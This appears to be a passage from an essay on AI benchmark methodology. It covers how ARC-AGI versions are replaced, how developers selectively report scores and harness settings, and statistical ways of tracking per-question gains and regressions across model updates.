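AI researcher François Chollet started the ARC-AGI series of tests in 2019. Its first two versions consist of visual puzzles, including the ones Morris and colleagues used in their Gemini example. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the series, describes each new version as addressing limitations that progress on the previous one had revealed.

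*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that contest entrants raised the best score on the original ARC-AGI test from 33% to 55.5% in 2024. Soon after the contest closed, a preview of OpenAI's o3 did far better. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives this progress as a reason for a harder version. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the fixed puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. A score of 100% means completing every level with no more actions than a baseline based on first-time human players. The late-2026 scores in the table are from ARC Prize's *Results*.

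| Version | Announced | Earlier best score | Best score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 33%, before the 2024 contest | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24%, in the 2025 contest | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5%, at launch | 100% |

The earlier scores for the first two versions come from contests whose entries must run offline. Commercial models scored higher. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and the company Poetiq had reached 54% by having Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers repeatedly. Even among contest entries, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

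Anyone who follows a single version of a benchmark will see a weakness fade, while looking only at the latest version will usually show a large gap. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, 92.5% on the second and 7.8% on the third.

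A steady rise in ability can produce both patterns. Suppose the designers make each new test hard enough that the best model starts at 5%, and replace it once a model reaches 85%. If every new model gains 1.2 in log-odds, each test will last for about four models. Scores on every test will rise from about 5% to 85%, and the series will never run out of failures. The designers could keep this going whether the models' abilities were becoming more or less even.

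This is a failure filter like the one for Humanity's Last Exam, except that it selects a whole format instead of single questions. Designers look for something that people can do and current models can't, so they aim for a low score at launch. The score shows that they found such a format, but not how many other possible formats models would have passed.

### The case for replacing a solved test

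ARC Prize designs its tests to measure what AI still lacks, not to estimate how uneven AI is on average. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt explains that the ARC-AGI series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, which he defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. He argues that the tests have to advance with the models, because a test that models have already solved can't show what remains. *ARC Prize 2025* describes the aim as tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI".

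That is a strong argument for a test meant to find missing abilities. One skill that people can learn and an AI can't is enough to show that the AI doesn't meet Kamradt's definition, even if someone searched for that skill. The human tests also guard against impossible tasks, since people can solve all of the ARC-AGI-3 environments.

It is a weaker argument for using the series to decide whether jaggedness is lasting. Following only the newest version favours the view that it is, because designers choose that version to be hard for current models, whereas following only an old version favours the view that jaggedness is temporary, because scores on a fixed test approach the maximum once models get good at it.

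How long each version lasts is more useful evidence. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, until o3. Claude Fable 5 reached 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 within 15 months of the benchmark's announcement, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in just over five months, though only in one of two test setups. These gaps seem to be closing faster, but the comparison also depends on the difficulty of each version, which the designers didn't set out to keep equal.

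If designers need more time and more attempts to find tasks that people can do but models can't, that is evidence that such tasks are becoming rarer. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which is meant to test the ability to invent new ideas, in the first quarter of 2027. It may reveal another gap between people and models if most people find it easy, but a low AI score would be weaker evidence of jaggedness if people also find it hard.

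The results also depend on which models someone tracks. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The best models had largely closed the gap by then, but this model's gap was still very large. Tracking only each year's highest score would miss this difference.

Models still fail some puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the oldest version. Ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all score exactly 98.5% on it. The models may share a weakness, or the puzzles they still fail may be faulty, as some questions in Humanity's Last Exam were.

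### The scores that developers announce

Developers benefit from good results, so their incentive is the opposite of that of people who search for failures. They can choose which tests, model settings and attempts to put in an announcement.

In one well-documented example, ARC Prize measured two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9% score. The scores differed because the tests used different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and stores information between moves. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from earlier moves and compresses long conversations.

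The choice can change which company leads. The adapter score for Fable 5.2 below is from ARC Prize's results page. The page doesn't name the harness, but it lists adapter scores for the other models here.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

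OpenAI could truthfully claim the top score with the adapter, and Anthropic could do so with the Standard harness. The choice of setup also affects how uneven a model's performance looks. Gemini 4 Argon scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so the gap between its scores on the first and third versions is either 1 point or 49 points, depending on the setup.

Before GPT-6 came out, OpenAI had argued for its settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It said the official harness understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with its reasoning retained and long conversations compressed.

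This objection is reasonable if people will use the model with those settings. A test that throws away useful reasoning may measure a weakness in the test software more than one in the model. The Standard harness has the advantage of comparing companies on the same terms. Publishing both scores, as ARC Prize did, lets readers choose the one that fits their question.

But OpenAI began looking at the settings because the scores were surprisingly low. Suppose a developer runs many tests, and mistakes in the setup lower some scores and raise others. If the developer investigates only the disappointing scores, it will correct the mistakes that lowered scores and leave the ones that raised them. The average will then be too high, even if every correction was justified.

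Rerunning only the bad results also introduces bias. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness that has models write each game's rules as a program and test it. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, reran every game that scored below 80 with Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score for each. They disclosed this rule, and much of the gain may have come from using a stronger model for the reruns. But retrying only low scores and keeping the higher result would raise the total even with the same model. If a model scores 100 on a game half the time and zero otherwise, its average on one run is 50. Rerunning each zero once and keeping the better result raises the average to 75.

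Choosing among tests has a similar effect. Suppose a new model is really 3 points better than the old one on each of 20 tests, and each measured gain includes random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the developer announces the five largest gains, they will average about 8 points. If someone repeats those five tests with both models, the expected average gain is 3 points.

An omitted result wasn't necessarily bad. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI gave no score for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, a test of economically useful work, although OpenAI defines AGI partly by such work. We can't tell whether OpenAI ran the test or how the model did. A developer may also have a good reason to drop a test. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used tests, at rates from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

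Developers can also prepare for a particular test. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a model's rank on Arena, a website where people vote on which model's answer is better, may partly reflect adaptation to the site. If so, a rising rank could overstate how much the model has improved outside Arena.

Selective announcements favour the view that AI failures are temporary, because they exaggerate the gains and hide remaining weaknesses. A developer could limit this by naming its tests and settings before seeing the results, running the old and new models on all of them, and explaining why it later drops any test. It should also check the settings on tests where the model did surprisingly well.

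## Following every question through a model update

A list of discovered failures can't show what a model update broke. Finding both what the update broke and what it fixed requires running the old and new models on the same full set of questions and comparing the results one question at a time.

Companies that build software on a commercial model have a practical reason to follow every question through an update, because they have to move to a newer version when the vendor retires the old one. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tracked 900 questions through three such moves: GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.4 directly to GPT-5.6 Sol.

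### Fifty runs before and after

Xu and Wu asked each model every question 50 times, keeping every setting the same except the model's name. They used 500 questions from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), 100 from Omni-MATH hard (olympiad mathematics) and 300 from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions.

The researchers chose these tests because, in a pilot study, many of the questions were ones that at least one model got right only some of the time. On MMLU-Pro, only 2 of 30 pilot questions were like that. This rule favours questions whose results can change, so other tests would probably show less change. It doesn't favour failures over successes.

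They then classified each question in four steps:

1. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of seeing so large a difference between the two models' counts if both had the same success rate.
2. Among 500 unchanged questions, up to 25 could pass the usual 5% cutoff by luck. The Benjamini–Hochberg method therefore sorts the N probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no more than 0.05 × k/N, where k is its place in the order, and accepts everything up to that point. On average, at most 5% of the accepted questions should be false alarms.
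3. The success rate must also have moved by at least 20 percentage points, so that the change matters in practice. A question that passes both tests counts as reliably improved or reliably worse.
4. A question that doesn't pass counts as about the same if the 95% confidence interval for its change lies entirely within 20 points of zero. Otherwise it is inconclusive.

As a check, Xu and Wu pooled each question's 100 answers, randomly split them into two groups of 50, and ran the classification again. They repeated this 1,000 times to build a permutation null, the range of outcomes to expect if the model's name made no difference. For every test and every move, at least 95% of the repetitions produced no changed questions.

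That is reassuring, but the Benjamini–Hochberg step nearly guarantees it, because the method should flag even one question at most 5% of the time when none has changed. The shuffle also can't detect a change in the service between collection periods. Xu and Wu finished collecting answers from GPT-5.4 before starting GPT-5.5, and from GPT-5.5 before starting Sol, so any such change would look like a difference between models.

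In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave models 30 mechanics problems with no possible solution. In the first round, Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs, and the older Opus 4.8 rejected 7 in one run. In a second round that began about a day later, with the same prompts and model names, Opus 5 rejected 12 and Opus 4.8 rejected 9, so most of the apparent progress between versions had disappeared. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the model behind the name had changed or whether the first three runs had understated Opus 5's normal variation.

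### Gains and losses behind each average

The table converts Xu and Wu's percentages into numbers of questions.

| Move | Test | Change in average score | Improved | Worse | About the same | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 points | 41 | 25 | 385 | 49 |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17 | 6 | 59 | 18 |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 34 | 25 | 167 | 74 |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 38 | 22 | 402 | 38 |
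| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9 | 15 | 67 | 9 |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 20 | 40 | 171 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 54 | 24 | 384 | 38 |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10 | 5 | 70 | 15 |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 32 | 40 | 163 | 65 |

Every row has both gains and losses. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, 92 questions improved and 56 got worse. Someone following only GPT-5.4's failures would have seen most of the improvements and few of the declines.

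Some changes did not last. On Omni-MATH hard, 23 questions changed in the first update and 24 in the next, but only 15 differed between GPT-5.4 and Sol. Both comparisons use the same 50 runs of GPT-5.5, so good luck in those runs would exaggerate a gain and then a loss. But the standard error of a success rate from 50 runs is at most 7 points, so luck can explain few of the changes of 20 points or more.

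The size of Sol's decline on IFBench depends on the grading. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points, while the loose score, which ignores certain differences in formatting, fell by only 0.04. Those formatting errors may break software that reads the model's output, though a person might not notice them.

Xu and Wu also drew one of the 50 answers at random for each question and model, to imitate a test run only once. Going by their average scores, the old models should have got about 1,020 answers wrong across the three moves, and the new model got 221 of those questions right. Only 120 of these 221 apparent fixes (54%) were on questions that had reliably improved. Another 25 were on questions that had stayed about the same, 66 on inconclusive ones, and 10 on questions that had become reliably worse. The single answers also showed no flip for 232 of the 457 reliable changes.

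### A test for reliable change from psychology

Psychotherapists face a similar problem when a client's score improves on a questionnaire that gives slightly different results each time. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, proposed dividing the change in score by the size of change expected from measurement error alone. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applied this ratio, called the reliable change index, to questions instead of clients.

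He asked 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each, at temperature 0.7, on two pairs of small open models: Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. A question's score is the share of its ten answers that were right. To estimate the reliability r of these scores, he repeatedly split the ten runs into two halves and measured how closely the halves agreed across questions. The standard error of measurement is then

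SEM = SD × √(1 − r),

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores across questions. The index is

RCI = (p₂ − p₁) / √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²),

where p₁ and p₂ are a question's scores on the old and new models. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change.

The standard errors were 0.058 for Llama 3 and 0.062 for Llama 3.1, so the denominator is √(0.058² + 0.062²), or 0.085. A question that went from four right answers in ten to six has an index of 0.2/0.085, or 2.35, and counts as improved. The smallest reliable change is 1.96 × 0.085, or 0.167, and scores move in tenths, so two extra right answers are always enough.

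| Update | Change in average score | Reliably improved | Reliably worse | No reliable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +1.6 points | 11.0% | 10.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.8 points | 15.3% | 12.7% | 72.0% |

A separate breakdown in the paper gives higher counts for Llama that don't match these shares.

The index is too lenient for questions of middling difficulty. A given model got most questions always right or always wrong, which pulled down the average measurement error that Cacioli applied to every question. If a model has a steady 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least two right answers about half the time, and the index would report each of those differences as a reliable change even though nothing had changed.

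Larger changes are more trustworthy. Among the questions the index flagged, the median change was 50 points for Llama and 90 for Qwen. If a question's underlying rate stays at 50%, two sets of ten runs differ by 50 points or more only about 4% of the time.

Cacioli also compared his counts with those produced by shuffling the version labels. For Qwen, the 306 improvements slightly exceeded the shuffle's 95th percentile of 299, but the 254 declines did not. These figures fit a shuffle that swaps each question's two complete sets of ten answers, which keeps the size of every change and randomizes only its direction. Unlike Xu and Wu's shuffle of individual answers, such a shuffle can't show how many changes were noise.

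His results by starting score show regression to the mean. Among Llama questions that started at 20% or less, 163 improved and none got worse. Among those that started at 80% or more, 105 got worse and none improved. Regression doesn't explain everything, since Llama got worse mainly in physics and Qwen in law. If regression were the only cause, both families should have got worse in the same subjects.

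### Flips without an update

Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 models on 294 questions and then repeated everything, with the temperature at zero and all other settings unchanged. The result changed for 221 (5.4%) of the 4,116 model-question pairs. The average score barely moved, because 115 answers went from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right.

The number of flips differed widely between models. Gemini 3.7 Flash had none in 294 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol had 7, and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32. Across all models, coding accounted for 73 flips and mathematics for only one, although each made up a seventh of the questions.

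The 5% flip rate is a share of all pairs, so it understates the problem for anyone tracking only failures. If the models got 20% of the pairs wrong, the first run had about 820 failures, and the 106 that became right (13%) would have looked fixed on an immediate retest at temperature zero.

An AI grader can add flips of its own. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two older OpenAI models changed their verdicts 2.8% and 7.9% of the time when they judged the same material again at temperature zero.

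### Predicting which successes a new version will lose

If researchers could predict which questions a model would start getting wrong after an update, they would need to retest only those. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to make such predictions for five updates of small open models, using six tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

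Updated models often lost many correct answers even when their average score rose. Gemma 2 scored 14.2 points higher than Gemma 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, but it missed 217 of the 880 questions that Gemma 1.1 had answered correctly.

On multiple-choice questions, the best warning sign was low confidence in the new model's answer, measured by the probability it gave to its chosen option. Given two MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, only one of which the update broke, this measure picked out the broken one 82% to 85% of the time. Without information about which questions the old model had answered correctly, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, where guessing gives 50%. On harder mathematics and on code, measures of how far the update had shifted the model's probabilities helped more often. No measure worked for every task and update, so retesting a random sample of old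 successes is still necessary.

Sheng and Lu used one temperature-zero answer per question, which hides the noise because a model may repeat the same guess every time. Suppose Gemma 1.1 either knew an answer or guessed evenly among ten options. To score 29%, it would need to know about 21% of the answers and guess another 8% correctly, so about a quarter of its successes would be lucky. A new version that guessed differently would lose most of those lucky successes without knowing any less.

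Cacioli's data show how often a single answer can mislead. Comparing one temperature-zero answer per question from each Llama model gave 329 flips, but his index found no reliable change in 83 of them (25%). The index found 425 reliable changes in total, and the single answers missed 179 of them (42%). The index is itself noisy, so these error rates are rough.

### A sound way to track failures

These studies suggest the following procedure:

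1. Search for failures, but keep a record of every question tried, including the successes, with the number of attempts, the exact prompt, the settings and the date.
2. Run the listed questions again on the same model and estimate their failure rates from the new runs only.
3. Choose control items at random from everything tried, without looking at the results, and run them equally often.
4. When a new model arrives, run both models on both groups of questions during the same days, alternating between them.
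5. Count the questions that improved and those that got worse, and report both numbers.
6. Write fresh variants of the listed questions and the controls, and run both models on those too.

Step 2 excludes the search result from the estimate, so a question that failed once in the search and four times in ten new runs has an estimated failure rate of 40%, not five out of eleven. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, applied the same principle to AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps. They wanted to know which single changed step would be most likely to make a failed attempt succeed. They ran each candidate change ten times. To avoid the winner's curse, they used five runs to choose the best change and the other five to measure its benefit, then averaged over 50 random splits of the runs.

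Yang and Wang's experiment shows why the controls and the count of losses matter. They paired each impossible problem with a solvable version. When they let models label a problem "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asked for the type of defect, Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 9, but solved only 19 of the solvable versions, down from 24. A list of only the impossible problems would have shown a complete repair and missed the drop in solved problems.

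Alternating the runs in step 4 helps because a change in the service would then probably affect both models' results on the same days. It can't rule out a change to only one model. Checking for that would require comparing each model's early runs with its late ones.

For step 6, the easiest variants to produce are rewordings of a question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, had one AI model reword test questions and others check that the meaning was the same. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, two answers to different wordings disagreed more often than two answers to the same wording. Qwen3 8B's answers to TruthfulQA questions, for instance, disagreed 6.6% of the time when the question was repeated and 17.2% when it was reworded. On MMLU, a typical model's recorded result was the opposite of its usual result across wordings for about 11%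 of questions. Rewording won't expose a memorized answer, though, so the set also needs variants in which the right answer changes.

### How many runs a question needs

A question with a 5% failure rate has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of producing no failures in ten runs, so ten clean runs are weak evidence that a rare failure is gone. At the usual 95% confidence level, they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

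| True failure rate | Chance of no failure in 10 runs | Chance of no failure in 50 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 299 |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 59 |
| 20% | 11% | practically 0 | 14 |
| 50% | 0.1% | practically 0 | 5 |

Showing that a failure rate has fallen takes more runs than seeing a failure once. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 40% on one question, a tester needs a little over 20 runs of each model. Detecting a fall from 5% to 1% takes about 280. These figures use the 5% significance level for a single question, and correcting for hundreds of questions requires more runs.

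Cacioli suggests that three runs per question are enough for a reliability of 0.90. This reliability measures how well the scores separate easy questions from hard ones across a whole test, which is much easier than following a single question. With three runs, a question with a 5% failure rate would show no failure 86% of the time.

Tracking a group of questions works better for rare failures. A hundred questions with a 5% failure rate, run ten times each, will produce about 50 failures. If the next model produces about 10, the improvement is clear, even though most of the questions had no failures under the first model.

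### Cost and the retirement of old models

A research group can afford to run short questions repeatedly. Lee's full set of 4,116 answers cost about $50 per run. Lee lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices and the answer lengths Xu and Wu report, their 45,000 answers from Sol would cost about $1,600, and a single pass through the 900 questions would cost about $33. Fifty runs of one SuperGPQA question would cost 75 cents, and fifty runs of one olympiad problem would cost nearly $6.

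Testing in two stages can reduce the number of answers needed. A tester could run each of 900 questions ten times on both models, then run the 200 whose success rates seem to have changed most another 50 times each. That takes 19,000 answers per model, compared with 45,000 for running every question 50 times. The tester used the first ten runs to choose the 200 questions, so the final estimates should exclude those runs. A random sample of the other 700 questions should also get 50 new runs each, to estimate how many changes the first stage missed.

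Long tasks are harder to repeat. Each of Yang and Wang's pairs needed two calls of up to 45 minutes for every model and run, so they used only 30 pairs. With tasks like these, a tester may have to settle for an average over the group.

Once a vendor retires a model, only its saved answers are left. Xu and Wu published all their models' answers, so other researchers can correct a wrong answer key or try another grading rule without access to the models. Lee kept only the grades, token counts and costs, so a corrected key would require new runs. Open models largely avoid the problem because anyone can keep a copy, and Cacioli ran all four of his on a single graphics card.

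Testers need to write the control items and fresh variants and run them on the old model before it is withdrawn, because its saved answers can't show how it would have handled questions that nobody asked it.
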